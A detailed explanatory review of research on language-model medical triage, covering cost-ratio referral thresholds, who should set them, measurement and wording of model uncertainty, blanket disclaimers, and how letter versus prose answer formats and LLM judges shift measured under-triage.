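Yamin and colleagues then tried to change the threshold. They told each model how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and re-estimated the ratio implied by its new answers. When they gave GPT-5-mini with reasoning a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies it sent to the emergency department rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. With the edge cases included, the increase was roughly 30%, and unnecessary referrals rose slightly.

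The models differed in how closely the recovered ratio followed the stated one. With reasoning on, it followed closely over most of the range for the GPT and DeepSeek models, and for GPT-5.4 it did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, it barely changed for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models. For both Claude models, it shifted in the right direction at every setting but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme, such as 0.1 or 100. Giving the models the probability threshold instead of the ratio produced similar results.

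The models whose referral thresholds barely changed kept referring patients at fairly low probabilities, even when the prompt specified a high threshold. A health system that tried to reduce unnecessary referrals by prompting one of these models with a higher threshold would have had little success, but it would not have missed more emergencies as a result.

The paper describes these instructions as ordinary language, like guidance from a clinical service, but the printed prompt is more technical. It includes a "cost function" with a value for each error, a reference to training in decision analysis and an instruction to make the choice with the lowest expected cost. This makes the task a short arithmetic problem, which may be why reasoning helped so much. It is unclear whether a sentence such as "when in doubt, send them in" would move the threshold as precisely.

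### Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases

A hospital can ask the model only for a probability and apply its own threshold instead of relying on the prompt. If the probabilities were well calibrated, the formula would give the right threshold directly. Since they usually aren't, Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, choose a target cost ratio and use the threshold that would have produced the lowest total cost on those cases.

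This can work because a threshold only needs the model to put cases in the right order. Imagine 100 reviewed cases, 16 of them emergencies, and a model whose probabilities are mostly far too low:

| Model's stated probability | Cases | Emergencies | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 40% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The hospital's target ratio is 5, so the formula gives a threshold of 17%. Applied to the stated probabilities, it would send only the last group to the emergency department. But the hospital can count the errors at each possible cutoff:

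| Refer at or above | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 5% | 1 | 25 | 30 |
| 2% (everyone) | 0 | 84 | 84 |

Each missed emergency counts as 5 in the last column. The best cutoff is a stated probability of 10%, which refers only the two groups whose actual rate is above 17%. A 10% cutoff would normally be right if a missed emergency counted as 9, so the hospital has to set this model's cutoff as if it did to get the referrals it wants at 5. This cutoff refers the right groups, but the probabilities are as wrong as before, and nobody should quote them to a patient.

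The method depends on the link between stated and actual risk staying the same. A model update or a different mix of patients can change that link, so the hospital would have to repeat the exercise from time to time. The method also needs a sample with enough emergencies. In the example, moving from the 5% cutoff to the 10% cutoff raises the number of missed emergencies from one to three, so a few unusual cases could reverse the ranking. Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds using the same vignettes for which they plotted the results, so those results show the best a threshold could have done on these vignettes. A threshold would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

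### Problems with the threshold explanation

The evidence that models differ mainly in their thresholds has several weaknesses, and the most serious is probably the small number of emergencies. The primary set contains only two, the asthma and diabetic emergencies, and its 512 other answers come from 16 scenarios. An AUROC of 0.95 or more therefore means that a model usually ranked two particular emergencies above 16 particular non-emergencies. The expanded set counts 20 scenarios as emergencies, but in 14 of them (448 of the 640 emergency variants) the physicians had accepted either the clinic or the emergency department. Under this definition, a model that sent the person with the swollen calf to a clinic tomorrow would have missed an emergency, even though the physicians considered that advice acceptable.

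A probability of "needing emergency care" may also include a value judgment. Whether a possible clot in the calf needs the emergency department tonight depends partly on how one weighs the two errors, while the presence of a clot is a matter of fact. The prompt asked for the probability that the patient did "genuinely need to be admitted to the emergency room now", so a high answer could reflect either caution or a high estimate of risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a related problem in treatment decisions. If the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, the calculation counts that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harms being weighed. A cleaner experiment would ask for the probability of a clot, or of serious harm within two days without treatment.

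The yes-or-no question ignores most of the distinctions in the four-level scale. It treats "monitor at home" and "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" as the same answer, so a model could tell someone with a spreading infection to stay home and score as well as one that sent them to a clinic. It also misses ChatGPT Health's over-triage of mild cases, because it counts "see a doctor within weeks" as correct for a sore throat. A full account would replace the single ratio with a table that rates the harm from each combination of what a patient needs and what the model recommends.

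*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the information behind its decision, using four diagnosis tasks and older models. If it does, also knowing the decision should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out. The amount was usually small: adding the decision reduced prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The researchers note that passing their tests would show only that a model's behavior is consistent with the belief it reports, not that the model holds that belief.

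Their next paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reports that putting a probability into the prompt changed the cost ratio implied by a model's decisions as well as its estimate of the risk, when it should have changed only the estimate. Probability and cost are therefore not independent in these models, even if they are separate in the mathematics. Asking models for their cost ratios was not a good substitute for inferring them from behavior. The reported ratios matched only 24% to 58% of the models' decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for the inferred ratios.

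A threshold explains only part of ChatGPT Health's record. At its actual false-alarm rate, the product caught fewer emergencies than it could have by applying one consistent threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest the product may not have followed any single cost ratio. They could not rerun the product, and its instructions and safeguards were never public. Every configuration they tested, including GPT-5-mini, leaned toward safety when measured against its own probabilities, but ChatGPT Health appeared to lean the other way. The difference could come from the product's instructions, from probabilities that were too low, or from how questions were asked in the original test.

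*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes the triage failures to the test's forced-choice format. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other models caught nearly all the same emergencies when they could answer only yes or no.

ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest more than one cause of under-triage. It named diabetic ketoacidosis but still advised waiting, which looks like a threshold problem. When it judged the asthma patient to be in no immediate danger, it seems more likely to have underestimated the risk. However, a model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. On this evidence, the threshold probably accounts for a substantial part of the under-triage, but the size of that part is uncertain.

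### Who should set the cost ratio

Medical data cannot determine the cost ratio, because the ratio expresses how much one outcome matters compared with another. Someone has to choose it, and there are four main candidates.

The patient has the strongest claim to set the decision threshold. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* that thresholds built into diagnostic AI are ethically problematic because patients differ in their attitudes to false positives and false negatives. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI illustrates their point with a suspicious scan, where one patient may mostly fear an unnecessary procedure and another may mostly fear missing a serious condition. The threshold calculation can include these differences. In the version by Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who considers the harms of treatment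 twice as bad has a threshold twice as high.

In triage, however, some of the harms fall on other patients, and the person asking has little reason to consider them. Most people have also never thought about how many unnecessary trips they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, and a frightened parent at midnight is poorly placed to work it out. A person without insurance may ask for a high threshold for seeking care because they can't afford the bill, and a model that simply complied would give poorer people more dangerous advice in the name of respecting their values.

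Clinicians have more experience of both errors, and medicine already decides collectively how to weigh one against the other. Yamin and colleagues note that protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks deliberately accept false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies. But individual physicians differ in their tolerance of risk, so "the clinician's ratio" for weighing them is an average that someone still has to choose. A health system can consider factors that neither a patient nor a physician sees, such as how full the emergency department is, but it may also save money when people stay away. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports the researcher Isaac Kohane's related argument that the human feedback used to train clinical AI can amplify the values of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers.

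For a consumer chatbot, the developer sets the ratio by default, because nobody else is involved when the person types the question. The developer is badly placed to set it, since it doesn't know the person, the local hospital or the price of a visit. It probably also has its own reason to prefer unnecessary trips to missed emergencies, since a missed emergency is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

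Yamin and colleagues propose that when nobody has specified priorities, a system should either ask about them or apply a clearly stated default that favors safety. The default seems more practical for someone with symptoms, who can respond to "I would send ten people to the hospital unnecessarily to avoid missing one emergency" more easily than they can come up with a ratio themselves. Someone in unusual circumstances can explain them, and a hospital that offers its own chatbot can set a different ratio for its patients. The default should favor safety because a missed emergency can permanently harm someone whom nobody is monitoring.

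The main objection to a cautious default is expense. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. This suggests that models may already lean toward recommending more care, and a cautious default could add to that, though the higher spending isn't necessarily waste.

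The size of the effect depends on how many of the people asking have an emergency. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. One model catches 94% of emergencies and sends 12% of everyone else to the emergency department. A second model catches every emergency but sends 28% of everyone else. These rates are the ends of the ranges that Yamin and colleagues found on their vignettes, and the rates for real messages would differ. The second model catches about one more emergency than the first and causes about 157 more unnecessary trips, or roughly 130 for each additional emergency. Someone with a cost ratio of 10, or even 100, should prefer the first model. A developer could use a stated cost ratio to decide which model to release, but could not decide from an instruction to err on the side of caution.

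## Forms of uncertainty statement and how well they match real uncertainty

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I swallowed a hard candy an hour ago and it still feels like there's a lump in my throat. It doesn't hurt." The message resembles the candy case that the *AcuityBench* physicians disagreed about, and it doesn't say whether the person can swallow, which is the deciding fact. A model can respond to this missing information in at least six ways.

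| Form | Example answer | What the person should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat verdict | "The candy has gone down and irritated your throat. Stay home and the feeling will pass." | Stay home |
| General disclaimer | "The candy has probably gone down. I'm not a doctor, and this isn't a substitute for medical advice." | Unclear |
| Verbal hedge | "This may just be irritation, but something could possibly be stuck." | Unclear |
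| Numerical confidence | "I'm 85% confident that this is only irritation." | Depends on how they weigh the other 15% |
| Conditional advice | "If you can swallow water and your own saliva normally, stay home, and see a doctor if the feeling lasts past tomorrow. If you can't, or if you are drooling, in severe pain or short of breath, go to the emergency department now." | Check whether they can swallow, then follow the matching advice |
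| Refusal to choose | "I can't tell from a message whether this is serious. Please ask a medical professional." | See someone, at an unknown place and time |

Only the flat verdict and the conditional advice name a level of care. The verdict is fine if the person can swallow and dangerous if they can't, while the conditional advice covers both possibilities. The general disclaimer would apply equally well to a sprained ankle. The refusal, though it sounds careful, could lead one person to book an appointment for next week and another to call an ambulance.

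The numerical answer is probably the most misleading. An 85% chance of irritation sounds reassuring, but it leaves a 15% chance that something is stuck. If missing a stuck object is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the referral threshold is 9%, so a 15% chance is high enough to justify going to the emergency department, though few people would work that out from "85% confident".

### Doubt about the cause and doubt about the level of care

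The 85% figure also describes only the cause of the lump, when the person needs to know what to do about it. A model can be unsure of the cause and still be sure what the person should do, as with the headache, fever and stiff neck that call for an emergency department whether or not the cause is meningitis. "I'm not sure what is causing this" would be honest, but it could make the person hesitate unless the model added that they should go now whatever the cause.

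The diagnosis can also be clearer than the level of care needed. If someone who drinks heavily stops and becomes shaky, the diagnosis is fairly obvious, but whether they can safely stay at home is much less so. That depends on facts such as how long ago they last drank and whether they have had seizures during withdrawal before. The risk from withdrawal was the deciding factor in two of the 20 cases that the independent physician reviewed for Linzmayer and colleagues.

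For triage, then, the uncertainty that matters is about the level of care. The answer should include doubt about the cause when it would change that level, as it does with the candy.

### The argument for stating uncertainty

The claim that a model is safer when it flags uncertainty rests on four premises:

1. The model can tell ambiguous cases from clear ones.
2. Its wording reflects the difference.
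3. The answer still contains a recommendation that the person can follow.
4. The person makes a better decision because of the uncertainty statement.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. A model that can't detect ambiguity will hedge about meningitis and sound sure about a swollen calf. If a model detects ambiguity but writes every answer in the same tone, the reader doesn't benefit from the detection. The refusal in the table acknowledges the uncertainty but gives the person nothing specific to do. Even a well-written answer can fail if frightened people skip the conditions or read a hedge as permission to wait, and only experiments with readers can show whether they do. Researchers can test detection and wording without patients, because both are properties of the model.

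### Measuring a model's uncertainty

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that language models typically give values between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five, and suggests that they may be imitating how people express confidence. An answer of "90%" may therefore reflect human habits of expression more than anything about the case.

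A second method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the model has to answer with a letter, a researcher can see, for example, that it gave C a probability of 0.7 and D 0.3. This works less well when the model answers in prose, because many different sentences give the same advice and the probability is divided among them. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may also have already chosen a letter in its reasoning, so the probability of that letter can be close to 1 even if the reasoning expressed many doubts.

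Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. One common measure of the variation is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers that chose level *k*. The entropy is 0 if all five answers are C, and 0.97 if three are C and two are D. In tests of models from 2024 and earlier, repeated sampling usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking the model for a number. But repeated sampling doesn't reveal an assumption the model makes every time. If a model always assumes that the person with the candy can swallow, all five answers will be "stay home" and the entropy will be 0.

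Finally, researchers can compare the answers of different models. This can reveal mistakes that only one model makes, but models trained on similar text and given the same instructions may make the same mistake.

None of these methods shows why a model is uncertain. The model may lack the knowledge a hard case requires (epistemic uncertainty), or the case itself may be ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). Looking up a guideline removes only the first kind.

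Whichever method produces the confidence figure, researchers usually check its calibration. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups (bins) by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Bin *m* contains *nₘ* of the *n* answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 70%, and gets 35 right in each group. Its accuracy is 70% in both groups, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

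An uncertainty statement has to separate doubtful cases from clear ones, and a low calibration error doesn't show that it can. A model that gave 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, and got 70 of them right, would have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found this problem in two open models. Both were strongly overconfident, and adjusting a single number to make every confidence less extreme removed most of the calibration error. But letting the models skip the questions they were least sure of helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

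The same paper tested a method that returns a set of answers guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee held in every setting, but the sets were informative only when the model was accurate. In triage, "C or D" could be a helpful answer, but "A, B, C or D" would always be correct and so wouldn't help anyone choose a level of care.

### Detecting ambiguous cases

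In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well several signals separate clear medical questions from vague ones. They had GPT-4o make exam questions from three collections vaguer by leaving out details, choosing less specific words or adding mild contradictions. They gave both versions of each question to four small open models. A useful signal should show more uncertainty for the vague version. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

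| Signal | AUROC across models and collections |
| --- | --- |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Variation in meaning across repeated samples | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Asking the model | 0.44 to 0.83 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.89 to 1.00 |

The probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations, the numbers one layer of the network computes at the end of the question, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a message asking how to treat a red, itchy rash scored 0.82. When the person added that the rash had appeared after they tried a new lotion and wasn't painful or spreading, the score fell to 0.39. The probe took about one second per question, compared with 10 to 35 seconds for the methods that used repeated samples.

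These results suggest that the models had information about vagueness that hardly affected their answers. However, the probe's scores may be so close to 1 partly because it learned to recognize GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions and none of the clear ones. Consistent with this worry, the probe scored lowest on a collection it hadn't trained on. That score, 0.89, was still far better than those of the other signals.

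Vague wording is only one source of ambiguity. A full description of the swollen calf would probably count as a clear question, even though physicians could still disagree about it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe measures how underspecified a question is and can't check whether the user's account is correct. The probe needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on ChatGPT, though OpenAI could.

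Linzmayer and colleagues came closer to testing clinical ambiguity. For each of their 217 ambiguous cases, they pooled five answers each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of the pooled answers chose the same level in 91.2% of cases, while the physicians' ratings were similarly concentrated in only 8.3%. On average, the pooled answers were also about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians' ratings. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the models were far more certain than the experts.

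The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The cases were selected for physicians' disagreement, so the physicians were bound to look uncertain. Variation in one model's repeated answers is also a different measure from disagreement among several physicians. A single physician with a steady attitude to risk might rate the swollen calf the same way five times and still consider it a close call. Likewise, a model that answers consistently isn't necessarily overconfident. A more direct test would check whether the models' answers vary more on ambiguous cases than on clear ones.

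The study shows that repeated sampling would rarely have flagged these cases. A product that flagged a case only when no level of care received a majority of the pooled answers would have missed more than nine in ten of them.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognize why physicians disagree about a case once they know about the disagreement. When given the physicians' conflicting ratings, GPT-5.4 usually named a deciding question that the independent reviewer also considered central. But the prompt revealed that the case was disputed, which a chatbot isn't told when a patient writes to it.

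### Agreement between two models

A clinic that receives hundreds of messages might run two models on each and send only the disagreements to a nurse. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, simulated this with 300 messages from a medical advice site and four categories that closely match levels A to D. They tested five pairings of small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 8B. The two models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages, depending on the pair. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time, and the rate depended heavily on the category:

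| Category both models chose | Share correct across the five pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Schedule a visit | 54% to 63% |
| Urgent review within 24 to 48 hours | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency | 45% to 56% |

Agreement was therefore a good sign when both models advised self-care but a poor one when both advised urgent review. Every model's prompt included an instruction to pick the more urgent category when unsure between two, which may partly explain this pattern. Two models that are both unsure between the same categories will tend to agree on the more urgent one, so their shared doubt can be mistaken for confidence.

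The errors fit this explanation. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both recommended urgent review for 66 messages, and by the study's labels they were right about 17. GPT-4o-mini missed only 10 emergencies in the whole set, so at least 39 of the 49 errors were too urgent.

The labels are fairly weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the first version, and two researchers then revised 38% of them, without a clinician to settle the difficult ones. The researchers, too, were supposed to choose the more urgent label in borderline cases. On some of the supposed errors, physicians may have agreed with the models or disagreed with each other. The self-care result is the most useful for a clinic because it suggests which messages might not need a nurse, but each pair agreed on self-care for only 47 to 75 messages. A sample that small could contain no missed emergencies even if a few would occur in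 a much larger stream of messages.

### Stated confidence in medical tests

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), the best-known medical test of stated confidence, found almost no connection between confidence and accuracy. It used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965. For each question, 12 models had to divide 100% among the four answer options.

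On average, the models were 76.1% confident when they were right and 74.4% confident when they were wrong, so the confidence figure alone would have given a reader almost no help in deciding whether to trust an answer. GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate models, averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong. No model had a gap of more than about six percentage points, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when wrong.

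Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o got 74% of questions right with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B got 46% right with an average confidence of 76%. Someone who trusted the more confident of their two answers would often have relied on the worse model.

All 12 models are now old, and newer ones seem better calibrated. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 got 82% to 84% right and was slightly underconfident. It was the only one with comparatively good calibration. The other four were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models.

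The researchers also added notes to the questions, ranging from "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain, but accuracy barely changed. In another experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Models varied widely in how often they chose it, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers concluded that models' confidence changes little when clinically meaningful information is missing.

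However, neither experiment removed any information about the patient. The notes warned of missing details, but none were missing, so a model that ignored the notes may have judged the question correctly. Deleting the right option leaves a question whose known answer isn't on the list. Choosing a wrong option with high confidence is a failure, but it doesn't show how a model would respond if the patient hadn't said whether they could swallow.

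*ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers more recent models but isn't about medicine. It gave 200 questions to 15 leading models and scored their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes most. Two models did better than the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in an exam, but in triage it can lead a model to hedge about a case that clearly needs an ambulance.

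*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a medical model's reported certainty is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. It attributes this to training models to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer, which raises accuracy but inflates confidence. This usual explanation for overconfidence fits the models in the study by Omar and colleagues well, but it fits GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since both had such training but were underconfident in these tests.

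The larger problem is that exam questions have one right answer. They can test whether a model is less confident on questions it is likely to get wrong, but they include no cases with two defensible answers. A model could be perfectly calibrated on them and still be unable to identify cases where the clinic and the emergency department are both defensible choices.

The triage experiments by Yamin and colleagues are more relevant. The probabilities of an emergency that newer models gave ranked the cases well, although their calibration was mostly poor. Asking a model about the patient may therefore produce a more informative number than asking it about its own answer, but the studies also used different models and cases.

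Free-text answers add another gap between a model's assessment and the advice it writes. Linzmayer and colleagues compared letter answers with free-text answers to the same clear cases, and when the two disagreed, the free-text answer was less urgent 91% of the time. Some of that gap depends on how the judge scored conditional advice. But when a model chooses D as its letter answer and opens its free-text answer with "contact your doctor", the text does not express the model's assessment.

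### Warnings attached to every answer

A warning tells the reader something about a case only if it appears more often in some cases than in others. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(a\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid a)\,P(a)}{P(w\mid a)\,P(a)+P(w\mid c)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose 30% of cases are ambiguous. If the model attaches a warning to every answer, a case with a warning still has a 30% chance of being ambiguous. If the model includes a warning in 80% of ambiguous cases and 20% of clear ones, a warning raises that chance to 63%, and no warning lowers it to about 10%.

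Current practice seems closer to the first situation. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, examined 908 answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 gave in July 2025 to 227 real patient questions. The study placed each answer on a five-step scale according to the strongest statement it contained:

1. No disclaimer
2. A general disclaimer
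3. Advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. Advice to see a doctor
5. Advice to see a doctor urgently

The models recommended seeing a professional, at least conditionally, in 97% of answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 recommended it unconditionally (step 4 or 5) in 88% to 89% of answers, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 74%. Yet a physician and a psychologist had judged 77 of the 227 questions to be low in urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. The published counts imply that the first three models each recommended a doctor unconditionally for at least 50 of those 77 questions. A user who reads "you should see a doctor" therefore can't tell whether the advice responds to something in their question or whether the model would have given it anyway.

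All four models gave more urgent answers to more urgent questions, and the trend was statistically significant for each. Most of the useful information was in step 5, the recommendation of urgent care. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended urgent care in 87 answers, only 9 of them to low-urgency questions. GPT-4o did so in 23 answers, 2 of them to low-urgency questions. GPT-4o therefore gave no urgent referral for at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions, although an ordinary referral may have been enough for some of them.

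GPT-4o did most of the scoring in the Reis study, and it chose step 3 less often than the physicians who checked a sample, so some of the answers scored as "see a doctor" may have been conditional. The study didn't assess whether the advice was correct, and all four models now have successors.

A standard disclaimer can't show which cases deserve more caution, but it may protect the developer legally or remind a new user that no physician has read the message. Evidence on whether it changes what people do is mixed.

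Conditional advice largely avoids this problem, because the conditions carry the information. A model can put "go now if you can't swallow your saliva" in every answer about something stuck in the throat, and the sentence will still separate the people who should go from those who can stay home. It works even if the model can't tell which of those messages are ambiguous. The model still has to choose the right signs, and a list of 15 warning signs under every answer would be little better than a disclaimer. The person also has to be able to check the signs. Anyone can try to swallow, but someone with unequal pupils may have no old photograph to show whether the difference is new.

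## When advice with conditions counts as under-triage

Suppose the 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes from the ChatGPT Health test describes only his symptoms to a chatbot and asks how urgently he needs care. The chatbot says this looks like ketoacidosis and tells him to check his glucose and ketones now, to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings are high or he can't measure them. Is this advice level C or level D?

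The answer's advice is that the man should go to the emergency department (D) if he has no ketone test strips or if his ketones are high. If they are normal, he should see someone today, which is more urgent than C (24 to 48 hours) but less urgent than D, and the four-level scale has no level between them. The advice gives a level of care for each case, but a benchmark records only one letter.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave this man's symptoms to six leading models, and all six gave roughly this answer. The judges scored most of the replies as C, which counted as a missed emergency.

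### The same cases by letter and in prose

*AcuityBench* provides the largest comparison of the two formats. In April 2026, Linzmayer and colleagues ran 12 models on the 527 cases with one agreed level, five times in each format, and used each model's most frequent answer. In the forced-choice format, the prompt explained the four levels and asked for a letter. In the free-text format, the model received only the patient's message, except that vignettes and some patient-portal messages were followed by a question about the case's urgency. GPT-4.1 then assigned a letter to each prose answer.

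For every model, prose lowered over-triage and raised under-triage. Six of the twelve are shown here:

| Model | Over-triage, letter | Over-triage, prose | Under-triage, letter | Under-triage, prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 3.6% | 16.5% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
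| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

When the two formats disagreed, the prose answer was less urgent 91% of the time. Linzmayer and colleagues report that answers in the emergency cases often open with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor or going to urgent care, and only later list the signs that call for an emergency department. The same structure improves the advice in mild cases, because level A means "stay home, and see a doctor if it lasts."

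GPT-5.4 got 77.2% of cases right in both formats, but in prose it made about twice as many under-triage errors and a third as many over-triage errors. Five models were significantly more accurate in prose and three were significantly less accurate. But 11 of the 12 models did worse in prose if an under-triage error counts as twice as bad as an over-triage error.

The format also changed which model was most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first when models answered with a letter but sixth when they answered in prose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. A company choosing a model for a chatbot that writes prose could therefore pick the wrong one if it looked only at letter scores.

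Two features of the test affect how far these results apply. First, half of the 527 cases are emergencies, where the only possible error is under-triage. Ordinary messages presumably include far fewer emergencies, so the same shift toward milder advice would reduce accuracy less and might improve it. Second, only the letter prompt included the information that D is for patients who need resources such as imaging or monitoring. That information may have made some models choose D more often, apart from any effect of the answer format.

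### How a judge turns prose into a letter

GPT-4.1 was instructed to score the main recommendation in each answer, taking into account how directly and prominently the answer recommended emergency care. Under the rubric, a C answer should not refer the person to emergency care, and a D answer should include a clear and direct referral as a main recommendation. The advice to the man with diabetes fits neither description because it refers him to the emergency department only under certain conditions, so a judge has to decide which description is closer.

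Two of the researchers checked the judge, GPT-4.1, by scoring 132 prose answers with the same rubric. GPT-4.1 agreed with one researcher on 75% of answers and with the other on 84%, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures exclude the answers that the researchers marked as unclear (one for one researcher, 15 for the other). If those answers count as disagreements, GPT-4.1 agreed with each researcher on 74% of answers, and the researchers agreed with each other on 64%.

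GPT-4.1 therefore applied the rubric about as consistently as a person would. It also didn't assign systematically lower levels of care than the researchers did, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the rise in under-triage. However, this check can't show whether the rubric treats conditions sensibly, because GPT-4.1 and the researchers all used the same one. The answers themselves were also hard to interpret. Two researchers using the same definitions disagreed about a quarter of the time on which level of care an answer recommended, and patients have to interpret the answers without a rubric.

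A different set of categories would avoid the problem in the opening example. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to classify what each answer tells the person to do now. Its most urgent category includes both same-day and emergency care, so the advice to the man with diabetes would presumably count as urgent whether or not he has test strips. Advice to seek care only if something happens later counts as self-care or monitoring.

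That distinction between present and future conditions seems right, and a judge who ignores every condition misses it. If the advice is "Go if your ketones are high," the man knows whether to go as soon as he tests himself. "Go if you get worse" leaves him at home for now, so it is fair to score it as advice to stay home.

### Four formats for the ChatGPT Health vignettes

The study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is a revised version of the paper that blamed the forced-choice format for ChatGPT Health's failures. The new version, from October 2026, adds a closer replication and makes a more limited claim. The researchers took the basic version of each of the 60 original vignettes and gave it to two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats:

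- the original prompt, which asks for an explanation, a letter and a confidence figure
- the original wording without the instructions about how to answer
- the same facts in a patient's own words, answered in prose
- the patient's words again, answered with a single letter and nothing else

Two language models scored the prose. They were told to score the primary recommendation and not the contingency advice, and their scores differed on 11.5% of answers.

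Over all 60 vignettes, the format made only a modest difference. Accuracy was 82% with the original prompt, 81% without its answer instructions, 79% for patient wording with prose, and 84% for patient wording with a letter. The four emergency vignettes, on which the original 52% figure rests, varied much more. The table shows how many answers counted as "go to the emergency department now", with two numbers where the judges differed:

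| Case | Original prompt | Original wording, prose | Patient wording, prose | Patient wording, letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
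| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the patient's own wording, the under-triage rate was 50% for prose answers and 21% for letter answers. Every prose answer scored below D got a C. The result can depend heavily on the judge. In the second row, one judge found one emergency referral among the six answers, and the other judge found five.

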